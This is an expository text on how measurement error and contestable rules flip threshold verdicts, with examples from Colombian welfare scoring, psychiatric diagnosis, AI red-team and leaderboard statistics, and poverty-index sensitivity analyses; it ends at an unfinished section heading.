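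In the 1990s the Colombian government began interviewing households to give each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score was a weighted sum of answers about housing, utilities, education, income and family members. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government designed the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

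Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula for the score. From 1998, the distribution of scores broke sharply at the cutoff of 47, with many more people at or just below it than just above, and the break grew over the following years. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody stood to gain from a low score, showed no such break.

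When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched. Officials had therefore seldom changed the final score directly, and any falsification must mostly have been in the answers. Camacho and Conover looked for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month, and flagged about 415,000 people in the places where this was most common. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but had the same recorded schooling, earnings and possessions, and all of them scored 31.

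Applicants may have cheated too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their belongings or borrowed children for the interview. But tens of thousands of matching answers under one supervisor more likely came from officials than from neighbours copying each other.

The pattern also fits a political motive, since a mayor's party could gain votes by making more families eligible. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. There was weaker evidence that it was smaller where more people read newspapers and where there were more community organisations, both of which make cheating riskier. Camacho and Conover found that neither changes in the economy nor a greater focus on poor neighbourhoods explained the break.

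When cases crowd near the cutoff, a small change in the rule flips more verdicts. Crowding also undermines a common way of testing whether a programme works. Economists often compare people just on either side of a cutoff, assuming they are alike except that only one group gets the benefit. In Colombia after 1997, officials had put some people just below the cutoff of 47, so the two groups were no longer alike.

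## Measurement error close to the line

In Colombia, officials changed verdicts by recording false answers. Verdicts can also change when answers are recorded honestly, because a test uses only a sample of the tasks an AI system might face. On a different sample, the same system would get a slightly different score, which may fall on the other side of the cutoff.

Suppose System A's scores of 72, 66, 58, 51, 44 and 20 per cent are its true success rates, meaning the share of all possible tasks of each kind that it would complete. The evaluator gives it *n* independent tasks per test. If the true rate is *p*, the score varies from one sample of tasks to the next with a standard error of

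SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

For the test with a true rate of 51 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 1.6 with 1,000. The binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching the 50 per cent pass mark on each test.

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 100 tasks | Chance of passing with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 66% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
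| 58% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 62% | 75% |
| 44% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 100 tasks per test, System A practically always passes the first two tests and fails the last. It needs four passes, so it must pass at least two of the other three. The chance that it passes the tests at 58 and 51 but not the one at 44 is 0.511. The other two pairs add 0.049 and 0.004, and passing all three adds 0.080. The total is 0.64, so the evaluator classes System A as below the cutoff 36 per cent of the time, although its true rates put it above.

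With 1,000 tasks per test, only the test at 51 per cent is still in doubt, and its chance of a wrong verdict falls to 25 per cent. With 10,000 tasks, that chance falls to 2 per cent. The number of tasks needed for a given certainty rises with the inverse square of the distance to the pass mark, so a true rate of 50.5 per cent would need four times as many tasks as 51 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 50 per cent, the result would stay close to a coin toss with any number of tasks. Adding tasks also can't correct for a badly chosen test or an unusual way of asking the questions.

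The system that scored 90, 88, 85, 84, 10 and 5 per cent also has no margin. But with 100 tasks, its fourth-best rate is more than nine standard errors above the pass mark, so retesting would almost never change its verdict.

### Accuracy and consistency

Educational testers use two measures of how far they can trust a verdict. Classification accuracy is the chance that the verdict matches the one the true score would give. Classification consistency is the chance that two equivalent tests give the same verdict. If a case gets the verdict "above" with probability *q* on each test, its consistency is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². With 100 tasks per test, System A's verdict has an accuracy of 64 per cent and a consistency of 54 per cent, so two evaluators who tested it separately would disagree almost half the time.

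Schools rarely test pupils twice, so Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, worked out how to estimate both measures from a single sitting. They start from the score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between pupils, and calculate how many right-or-wrong questions would give an equally precise score. They then estimate how true scores are distributed, use the binomial distribution to find how often a pupil with each true score would land on either side of the cutoff, and average over all pupils. The method also works for weighted totals. In most of their checks, the estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values.

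Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, applied the method to 500 seventh-grade pupils who took a mathematics test. About 36 per cent of them reached the cutoff. Estimated accuracy averaged 90 per cent across all pupils and consistency 85.5 per cent, but both were lowest for pupils near the cutoff. On a science test with three cutoffs, consistency was only 71 per cent, which Lee attributes partly to the larger number of categories.

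The estimates also depend on what counts as an equivalent test. Livingston and Lewis in effect assume that the second test draws new questions at random, so it may be a little harder or easier. When Lee assumed instead that the second test had questions with identical properties, consistency on the mathematics test rose to about 88 per cent. An AI evaluator can similarly rerun the same tasks or draw new ones, but rerunning them leaves out the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

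### Agreement beyond chance

Two assessors can agree often just because most cases get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On Lee's mathematics test, *p*ₒ was 0.855 and *p*ₑ was 0.554, which gives a kappa of 0.675.

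Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, it tested the manual's diagnoses at eleven academic centres. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how often two clinicians reached the same diagnosis after interviewing the same patient separately. The clinicians used their usual interview methods and did not know of any previous diagnosis. The table gives the kappas for one site in Houston, the share of patients there with each diagnosis, and the rates of agreement calculated from these figures.

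| Diagnosis | Share of patients | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa | Chance that the second clinician confirms a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 42% | 85% | 51% | 0.69 | 82% |
| Major depression | 36% | 65% | 54% | 0.25 | 52% |
| Mild traumatic brain injury | 8% | 91% | 85% | 0.36 | 41% |

The clinicians agreed most often about brain injury, but mainly because they agreed that most patients did not have it. When one diagnosed it, the other usually disagreed. For depression, the second clinician confirmed only about half of the diagnoses. Across the four sites that tested it, the kappa for depression was 0.28 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.42.

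Some of these patients were probably close to the cutoff of five symptoms, but the interviews were another source of disagreement. Clinicians ask different questions, and patients may describe themselves differently on another day. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, removed this source by giving 1,038 doctors in 19 countries written cases to diagnose. On the one case of depression, 88 per cent chose the expected diagnosis. That suggests the interviews matter a great deal, although one clear-cut case can't show how doctors would judge borderline patients. Over all nine cases, any two doctors agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. On a case of schizophrenia, 37 per cent chose the expected diagnosis, the lowest share for any of the nine.

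Standards for an acceptable kappa have also changed. Boberg and colleagues point out that leading researchers in the 1970s called only values above 0.7 satisfactory, while the DSM-5 trials called 0.4 to 0.59 "good" and 0.6 to 0.79 "very good". The pooled kappa for PTSD, 0.67, is very good by the newer standard but unsatisfactory by the older one.

### Clean red-team results

Red-teamers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. If several hundred prompts produce no harmful response, the developer may conclude that the model is safe enough. This is a threshold verdict, and sampling error can easily produce it. If a model responds harmfully to a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts produce no harmful response is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

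*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this formula to several public sets of test prompts, including StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and AdvBench (520). The largest set has 2,100 prompts.

| True harm rate | Clean result on 313 prompts | On 520 | On 2,100 | On 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
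| 1 in 10,000 | 96.9% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts therefore gets a clean result on StrongREJECT almost three times in four. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take 2,995 prompts. Only 299 are needed for a harm rate of 1 in 100, so these tests work well for common kinds of harm. The harm rates are assumptions, and nobody knows the true rate for rare catastrophic harms.

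A developer can make the claim more precise by reporting an upper bound on the harm rate. If none of 520 independent prompts produces a harmful response, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. Such bounds also make tests of different lengths comparable. The rule "no harmful responses" doesn't, because it is much stricter with 2,100 prompts than with 313.

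These figures assume independent prompts, but test designers often write many prompts from one template. If the prompts come in groups of *m* and responses within a group have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur also describes a case in which the unit of counting was unclear. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. This count shows how many prompts ever produced such a response, but not how often a user would receive one.

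Better red-teaming can achieve more than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts for the same effect, if a dangerous model did harm once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. But if the team would also succeed against 85 per cent of safe models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. An evaluator therefore needs to know the method's success rate on safe models as well as on dangerous ones.

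Comparing two models takes more data than checking one against a limit. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 100 prompts is unlikely to get through 299 prompts without a harmful response. An evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that another model's harm rate is half as high.

### Small leads on a leaderboard

Sampling error affects rankings most when neighbouring scores are close. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions. For each of the 394 pairs of neighbours, it divided the higher model's lead by the standard error of that lead. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 of the 394 leads fell short of the 1.645 needed to pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

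The ranking as a whole may still be reliable despite this result. Sorting models by score puts each one next to those with the closest scores, so small gaps between neighbours are expected, and models far apart in the list may still differ clearly. A verdict against a fixed pass mark doesn't depend on the gaps between neighbours, so a model ten points above the mark keeps its verdict even if its neighbour's score is almost identical.

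Yang and Chen mainly studied a different error, which affects both cutoffs and rankings. A developer may test many versions of a model privately and submit only the best, which is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, though on a different leaderboard. The simplest correction takes the probability of getting such a large lead by luck and multiplies it by the number of versions tried. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, which has a probability of 0.45 per cent, so after correction it remains statistically significant if the developer tried at most 11 versions. The correction is too strict when the versions are similar, since they tend to get the same questions wrong. Under the assumptions Yang and Chen tried, 27 similar versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

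Reporting only the best of several results can also make a system pass when its true success rate is below the pass mark. A system with a true success rate of 49 per cent has a 46 per cent chance of completing at least 50 of 100 tasks. If its developer tests it on five fresh sets of 100 tasks and reports only the best result, the chance that the reported score is at least 50 rises to 95 per cent.

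### How the questions are asked

Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the test. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 ways, varying the order of the options, the prompt format, and the scoring method. Parupudi scored either the model's written answer or the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. A reasonable evaluator might use any of the 26 combinations.

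The model gemma4-31b scored between 31 and 89 per cent, depending on the setting. With so many questions, sampling error on its usual score of 88 would be only about one point either way. A confidence interval calculated from one setting would therefore greatly understate how much the score could change, and adding questions in that setting would not help.

Parupudi focuses mainly on ranking. Four of the 12 models came first in at least one setting, although two of them did so in only one setting each, by margins of one and three questions. Parupudi also calculated that, on average, 95.7 per cent of the lead between neighbouring models came from questions on which at least one model's result changed with the setting. But for each pair, only 2 to 9 per cent of the questions had stable results for both models, so a lead spread evenly over all questions would have given a similar figure.

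The range of scores matters more when they are judged against a cutoff. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, nine of the 12 models pass in some settings and fail in others. The lowest scores come from probability-based scoring, which some evaluators would reject for chat models. The right setting also depends on what the evaluation is for. To find out whether a model *can* do something dangerous, an evaluator should look for the setting where it does best, because a low score may only mean that the format did not suit the model. Someone choosing a model for a particular product should test it in the setting the product will use.

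### A third verdict

When the measurement is too imprecise to decide, an evaluator can say so. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, set out such a rule for the software that detects cars in a self-driving vehicle's laser scans. For a test of ability, the rule uses a confidence interval, which is a range calculated so that it contains the true rate with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent:

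- above, if the whole interval is at or above the pass mark
- below, if the whole interval is below the pass mark
- undetermined, if the interval includes values on both sides

If System A scores 72 on a test of 100 tasks, the 95 per cent interval runs from 63 to 80, which is entirely above the pass mark of 50. If it scores 51, the interval runs from 41 to 61 and the verdict is undetermined. The verdict is also undetermined for GPT-6.1 Sol on EverydayBench, where it passed 38 of 77 tasks and needed 39 to reach half. If those tasks are a random sample of everyday tasks, the 95 per cent interval for its true pass rate runs from 38 to 60 per cent.

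The same rule works for a limit on harm. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, the test puts its harm rate below 0.57 per cent. The model therefore meets a limit of 1 per cent, but the verdict for a limit of 0.1 per cent is undetermined. AI developers reach a similar verdict when they say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

### From one test to a count

To apply the rule to a count, the evaluator first adds up the weights of the tests that are clearly above their pass marks, which gives the lowest score compatible with the data. Adding the weights of the undetermined tests gives the highest:

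*c*_low = Σ *w*ⱼ over the tests that are above

*c*_high = *c*_low + Σ *w*ⱼ over the tests that are undetermined

The overall verdict is "above" if *c*_low ≥ *k*, "below" if *c*_high < *k*, and otherwise undetermined.

A 95 per cent interval gives the wrong verdict on a single test at most 2.5 per cent of the time, because a system that is truly above the mark can only be wrongly classed as below it, and vice versa. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one wrong verdict can reach 14 per cent. Patel and Jung therefore divide the permitted error by the number of results an argument relies on, which for six tests widens each interval by about a third. The table shows the wider intervals for System A, assuming it gets the same six scores with 100 tasks per test and with 1,000.

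| Score | Interval with 100 tasks | Verdict | Interval with 1,000 tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 59–82 | above | 68–76 | above |
| 66% | 53–77 | above | 62–70 | above |
| 58% | 45–70 | undetermined | 54–62 | above |
| 51% | 38–64 | undetermined | 47–55 | undetermined |
| 44% | 32–57 | undetermined | 40–48 | below |
| 20% | 12–32 | below | 17–24 | below |

With 100 tasks per test, System A could truly be passing anywhere from two to five tests. With 1,000 tasks per test, that range narrows to three or four, so the overall verdict is "above" with a cutoff of three, undetermined with a cutoff of four and "below" with a cutoff of five. The evaluator would need about 17,400 tasks to settle the fourth test at a score of 51.

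Dividing the permitted error by six is stricter than necessary for some cutoffs. Under the intersection rule, a system that truly fails one test can come out "above" only if that test gives the wrong result, so the evaluator can use the full permitted error on every test when checking for "above". Under the union rule, a wrong pass on any of the six tests is enough, so dividing by six is necessary. With a cutoff of four, the hardest case is a system that truly passes three tests and fails three. It comes out "above" only if at least one of the three failures looks like a pass, so dividing by three is enough. Guarding against a wrong "below" at this cutoff requires a separate calculation, in which the evaluator divides by four.

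All of these calculations need the number of independent results, which can be far smaller than the number of measurements. Patel and Jung tested 240 combinations of driving conditions, error limits and other choices. When they treated every frame of a recording as independent, 168 of the 240 had a definite verdict. But frames half a second apart show almost the same scene, and when they counted each recording as one result, only 5 did. To show that an error rate is below a limit α, with a chance δ of being wrong, the evaluator needs at least

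*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent results, even if no error occurs. For a limit of 1 per cent and a δ of 2.5 per cent, that is 368 recordings. One of their two datasets had 67 available for the test, and the other had about 21.

Repeated attempts at the same AI task tend to give similar results, so each one adds less new information. If an evaluator runs 20 tasks 50 times each, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 results carry only about as much information as 39 independent ones.

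## Testing a verdict by recomputing it

Evaluators don't have to agree on the indicators, weights and cutoffs if every version they could defend gives the same verdict. They can test this directly by recomputing the verdict under the alternatives. The test needs a plausible range, meaning the choices that informed people could reasonably defend, because almost any verdict flips under some absurd rule. Methods search different parts of that range, and each can miss some of it.

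### One choice at a time

Suppose System B, which passed five of the six tests, scored 80, 75, 70, 62, 53 and 30 per cent. The evaluator's rule uses all six tests, a pass mark of 50 and an overall cutoff of two thirds. Other evaluators might defend a pass mark of 45 or 55, a cutoff of 0.6 or 0.8, or a list that omits one test.

The simplest procedure is to change one of these choices at a time, keeping the others as they were, and recompute the verdict. Here that gives ten alternatives (two pass marks, two cutoffs and six shorter lists), and System B is above the cutoff in all of them.

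But the verdict is less secure than this suggests. With a pass mark of 55, System B passes only four of the six tests, which just meets a cutoff of two thirds. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 as well would flip the verdict. So would dropping one of the four tests System B still passes, since it would then have three of five. Each change reduces the margin, but it takes two to eliminate it. Changing one choice at a time makes the cause of any flip obvious, but it misses these combinations.

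### Leaving out one indicator

Leaving out each indicator in turn is a special case of this procedure. It shows whether a verdict depends on a single test, but it can miss that dependence when two tests are nearly the same. System A passed four of six tests and falls below the cutoff if the evaluator drops any one of those four. Suppose the evaluator adds a near-copy of one of those four tests and System A passes it too, for five of seven. System A then keeps at least four of six whichever test is left out, so the verdict seems robust. But leaving out both the original and its copy gives three of five, and the verdict flips. Evaluators should therefore also leave out whole groups of similar tests.

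The result also depends on what happens to the removed indicator's weight, which is usually redistributed among the remaining indicators. Because the method only removes indicators, it can't show the effect of adding one that the measure's designers never considered.

### Every combination

A full grid tries every combination of the options. For System B, 3 pass marks, 3 cutoffs and 7 lists make 63 combinations. System B is above the cutoff in 54 of them. The other nine all have a pass mark of 55 together with a stricter cutoff, a shorter list or both.

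The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten choices with three options each give 59,049. A grid also covers only the options someone included, and counting its cells treats every combination as equally reasonable.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports both a grid and a leave-one-out test for an index that ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI. Of the grid's 47 variants, 42 come from crossing seven ways of putting the indicators on a common scale with three sets of weights and two kinds of average. The other five combine countries' ranks instead of their scores.

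The index looks extremely stable in the leave-one-out test but less stable in the grid. Dropping the most influential indicator, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, moves all the countries by a combined total of 34 places, or an average of a quarter of a place each. In the grid, about a third of countries move more than ten places, even among the variants with linear scales. South Africa, 77th in the published ranking, has a reported range of 48th to 79th. The results differ because no single indicator matters much among 38, whereas a change in the weights or the averaging affects all of them at once.

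The largest changes came from geometric averages, which penalise uneven results, especially when combined with equal weights. Adeleke and colleagues leave these variants out of their published ranges. They use 15 variants with linear scales and ordinary averages, and discard each country's highest and lowest rank. They argue that this matches the assumptions of the index, in which many countries score zero because AI policy is so new. But a range that excludes the variants with the largest changes will understate how much the ranks vary, unless nobody could reasonably defend those variants.

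### Random draws and Sobol indices

When there are too many combinations to try, an evaluator can sample them with a Monte Carlo analysis. The evaluator assigns a probability to each option, then draws one option at random for every choice and recomputes the verdict, repeating these last two steps thousands of times. The share of draws in which the system is above the cutoff estimates the share over the whole range. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of this estimate is at most half a percentage point.

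The draws can also show which choices cause the flips. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola proposed this for indices in 2005 and tried it on a United Nations index of countries' technological achievement. The handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) includes robustness analysis among its ten steps for building an index. The usual tools are two numbers named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

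*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the result (1 for "above" and 0 for "below"), *X*ᵢ is one of the choices, such as the pass mark, and *X*₋ᵢ is all the other choices. The first-order index, *S*ᵢ, which is the correlation ratio that Paruolo and colleagues use, is the share of the variance in *Y* that would disappear, on average, if evaluators settled choice *i*. The total index, *T*ᵢ, is the share that would remain, on average, if they settled every choice except *i*.

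System B's grid is small enough to calculate both exactly. The system is above the cutoff in 54 of 63 combinations, so the variance of *Y* is 0.857 × 0.143, or 0.122. It is always above the cutoff with a pass mark of 45 or 50, and in 12 of 21 combinations (0.571) with a pass mark of 55. The variance of these three averages (1, 1 and 0.571) is 0.041, a third of the total variance.

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
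|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Overall cutoff | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| List of tests | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The first-order indices add up to only 0.50. The other half of the variance comes from combinations of choices, which is why changing one choice at a time did not change the verdict. The pass mark is the choice most worth settling. If the evaluators agreed on a pass mark no higher than 50, they could leave the cutoff and the list open, because System B would be above the threshold in every remaining combination.

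Sobol indices show each choice's share of the variation in a verdict, but not the size of that variation. Even if a verdict flipped in only one draw in 10,000, a choice could have a total index of 0.9 and might look important, so an evaluator should also report the share of draws that flip the verdict. The standard formulas assume that the choices are independent. But someone who wants a high pass mark may accept a lower overall cutoff in exchange, and independent draws then give too much weight to rules that are strict or lenient in every respect.

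### The share of weightings

If only the weights are in dispute, the evaluator can use stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis to report the share of weightings that put a case above the cutoff. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, apply this method to the Global AI Index, the news company Tortoise Media's ranking of 62 countries with fixed weights. They draw many sets of weights at random and calculate each country's probability of taking each place in the ranking. The method can also sort cases into classes, so it suits threshold verdicts.

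The table gives these shares for the four invented systems, with six tests and a cutoff of two thirds. The third column treats every possible weighting as equally likely. The last column allows only weightings in which each test's weight is between 1/12 and 1/4, which is half to one and a half times an equal share of 1/6.

| System | Tests passed | Above, all weightings | Above, moderate weightings |
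|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 87% | 100% |
| A | 4 | 54% | 50% |
| C | 3 | 21% | 0.3% |
| D | 2 | 5% | 0% |

System B is certain to pass if the evaluators agree that no test should count for more than a quarter of the total. If they accept any weighting, it fails in 13 per cent of draws, mostly those that give a very large weight to the one test it failed. System A, which has no margin, is about as likely to pass as to fail in both cases.

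A share of 87 per cent describes disagreement about the rule, not the chance that System B has the ability. The evaluator also still has to decide how to draw the weights, because "at random" is ambiguous. A common shortcut is to draw six numbers between 0 and 1 and divide each by their sum, but this produces too many weightings with nearly equal weights. Drawing the six numbers from an exponential distribution instead gives every weighting the same chance.

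The share also leaves out rules that weights on single indicators cannot express. Campello and colleagues repeat their analysis with the Choquet integral, a formula that can weight pairs of indicators as well as single ones. It can express the earlier rule for breaking into a network, in which either of two pairs of abilities is enough. Each pair gets a weight of one half, single abilities get none, and the cutoff is one half.

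### The global poverty index under 247 alternatives

Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analyses in poverty measurement*, recomputed the global MPI for 101 countries with 5.7 billion people. They used 10 overall cutoffs, from the union rule to the intersection rule. They also tried all 231 possible weightings of the three groups (health, education and living standards) in steps of 5 percentage points, including some that give one or two groups no weight. They then made six shorter indicator lists by dropping one living standards indicator at a time and sharing its weight among the other five.

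They treated as plausible the 21 weightings that give each group between 25 and 50 per cent, and cutoffs from one fifth to one half. In most of the analysis they changed one choice at a time. They marked the study as an early draft, and several of them help produce the index they tested.

They measured stability in two ways. One was the Jaccard overlap between the people classed as poor under the published rule and under the alternative. The other concerned regions within a country. For each pair of regions, a statistical test gives one of three results: the first region has a significantly higher poverty rate, the second does, or there is no significant difference. In a country with *G* regions, the share of agreeing comparisons is

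*R* = (pairs with the same result under both rules) / [*G*(*G* − 1)/2]

An *R* of 1 means every comparison came out the same. The measure is coarse for countries with few regions. Five regions, for example, make only ten pairs, so a single change lowers *R* by 0.1. It also counts a difference that stops being significant as a disagreement, even though neither region has overtaken the other. *R* could be calculated for 98 countries, covering 1,226 regions.

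| Change to the rule | Agreement on regions (*R*) | Overlap of the people classed as poor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall cutoff from 1/5 to 1/2 | above 0.7 for most countries | follows from the poverty rates |
| Plausible weights | 0.85 or more in seven of eight countries shown in detail | mostly 0.65 or more, but 0.55 or less in about 10% of cases |
| One living standards indicator dropped | commonly 0.8 or more | often 0.6 to 0.8 |

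For two cutoffs, the overlap is the higher cutoff's poverty rate divided by the lower one's. The formula in the 2019 draft appears to be inverted, since it can never produce a value below 1.

This overlap varies between regions, according to figures in Alkire et al. (2022), the paper on the revised index. The figures cover the usual cutoff of one third and a cutoff of one half, both within the plausible range. In sub-Saharan Africa, 560 million people were poor at the lower cutoff and 342 million at the higher one, an overlap of 61 per cent. In South Asia, the numbers were 546 million and 200 million, an overlap of 37 per cent.

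Weights had less effect in most countries, but not in all. The last column of the table covers 2,121 cases, each of which is one country under one plausible weighting. The overlap was 0.55 or less in roughly 210 of them, spread over 46 countries. If two rules class equally many people as poor, an overlap of 0.55 means that 29 per cent of those who are poor under one rule are not poor under the other. Alkire and colleagues found many cases, including some with plausible weights, in which the poverty rate hardly changed while the overlap fell substantially.

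The overlap was highest in very poor countries such as Niger, partly because about 90 per cent of people there are poor under the published rule, which leaves little room for two rules to select different people. In Algeria and Thailand, where at most 2 per cent of people are poor, very unequal weights reduced the overlap to between 0.05 and 0.15. Verdicts on individual households are therefore least stable where poverty is rare, which is also where a programme most needs to pick out the right people.

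In India, raising the weight of living standards to 45 per cent lowered the overlap to 0.70, mainly by adding households with poor living conditions that had been just short of the cutoff. No calculation can settle whether those households should count as poor, but recomputing the verdict shows that the answer affects many people, which gives a government reason to debate it.

### Why dropping a minor indicator matters

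The six living standards indicators have the smallest weights in the index, at 1/18 each, yet dropping one could change the set of poor people as much as using very unequal weights would. This is because the weights of the other five rise from 1/18 to 1/15. Take a household with one health deprivation that also lacks clean fuel, electricity and safe water. It scores 3/18 + 3/18, exactly the cutoff of one third, so it counts as poor. Without the fuel indicator, it scores 1/6 + 2/15, or 0.30, and is no longer poor.

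In a country with all ten indicators, every household that stops being counted as poor after such a change has one health or education deprivation and exactly three living standards deprivations, including the dropped one. The only households newly counted as poor are those deprived in just the five remaining living standards indicators, because their scores rise from 5/18 to 5/15.

Dropping a common deprivation should therefore reduce the overlap most. The overlap did fall most often when the dropped indicator was cooking fuel, housing or sanitation, which Alkire et al. list as the three most widespread deprivations in the developing world. The 2019 study describes its results as a lower bound because it dropped no health or education indicators, which each weigh three times as much as those it did drop. Some surveys already lack one health indicator, so dropping the other would have removed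 health from the index.

The study also changed the list of indicators and the overall cutoff together. With the usual cutoff, dropping an indicator lowered a country's poverty rate by up to about 10 percentage points. Under the union rule, some rates fell by 10 to 30 points or more, because people deprived only in the dropped indicator no longer counted as poor. Comparisons between regions also changed more often under that rule. Changing the weights, by contrast, makes no difference under the union rule unless one of them is zero. In Algeria and India, the two countries for which the study shows this, the overlap between weightings tended to fall as the cutoff rose.

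Alkire and colleagues conclude that the index is "rather insensitive to local parameter variations in most instances". That fairly describes comparisons between regions but overstates the stability of results for households, since removing even one of the least important indicators can alter a fifth to two fifths of the combined set of poor people. The study also kept all the pass marks fixed and, apart from the test of the list and the cutoff, mostly did not test combinations of changes, so it could have missed some flips, as could the ten separate tests of System B.

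### Other tests of the same index

In *Measuring Acute Poverty in the Developing World*, Alkire and Santos (2013) had already tested whether the ranking of countries held in the original version of the index, which covered 104 countries. They did not compare the sets of people classed as poor.

They first changed the definitions of the indicators, for instance by counting wasted children instead of underweight ones, or by requiring piped water and a flush toilet. Then they gave half the weight to each of the three groups of indicators in turn. They compared the country rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of countries has the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed. The lowest correlation for the changes of definition was 0.86. The three new weightings each had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original ranking, so at least about 94 per cent of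 pairs kept their order.

They also used a stricter test, in which a pair of countries counts as robust only if its order is the same under all the alternatives. By this test, 88.7 per cent of pairs were robust to the four weightings. For overall cutoffs of 20, 33 and 40 per cent, they resampled the survey data 1,000 times and required that the two countries' confidence intervals not overlap at any cutoff. Of all the pairs, 87.4 per cent passed. Among the countries of Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where poverty is low and more of the surveys lacked an indicator, only 44.3 per cent did.

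The 2022 paper repeated these tests on the revised index, with cutoffs from one fifth to one half. Of the pairs of countries compared, 94 per cent kept their order across the cutoffs and 90 per cent across the weightings. These shares are not directly comparable with those of Alkire and Santos, because they exclude pairs that did not differ significantly in the first place. Including those pairs lowers the 94 per cent to 90.5 per cent.

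A footnote by Alkire and Santos matters more for individual verdicts than any of these correlations. On average across the 104 countries, 17.6 per cent of poor people scored exactly one third. In the 63 countries with all ten indicators, the figure was 14.1 per cent, so a cutoff of 0.34 would have reclassified about one poor person in seven as non-poor even where the data were complete. The ranking of countries might barely have changed, since every country would have had fewer people counted as poor.

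### Stable ranks and changed tiers

The same contrast appears in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), which scores 30 countries and the European Union from 0 to 100 on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems can feel. The score is a weighted average of six categories, and cutoffs at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points divide the scores into tiers.

When Rost moved the two largest weights up or down by 5 percentage points, the rank correlation with the original order stayed above 0.99, yet up to two jurisdictions changed tier. With a much more uneven set of weights, the correlation was still 0.957, but 10 of the 31 jurisdictions changed tier. A rank correlation can't detect such changes because it measures only the order of the scores, not their position relative to the cutoffs. France scored 40.45 and Austria 39.25, so a shift of less than a point could move either across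 the cutoff of 40 without changing their order.

The scoring was a larger source of uncertainty than the weights, and a test that varies only the weights cannot detect it. Language models proposed the scores and people reviewed them. For 15 jurisdictions, Rost compared at least three rounds of scoring and found that the standard deviation between rounds averaged 4.4 points. The Netherlands ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, which covers two tiers. Rost writes that the United States kept its tier in every round, but its reported range of 38.5 to 50.3 also crosses the tier boundary at 40.

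### The smallest deletion that changes the result

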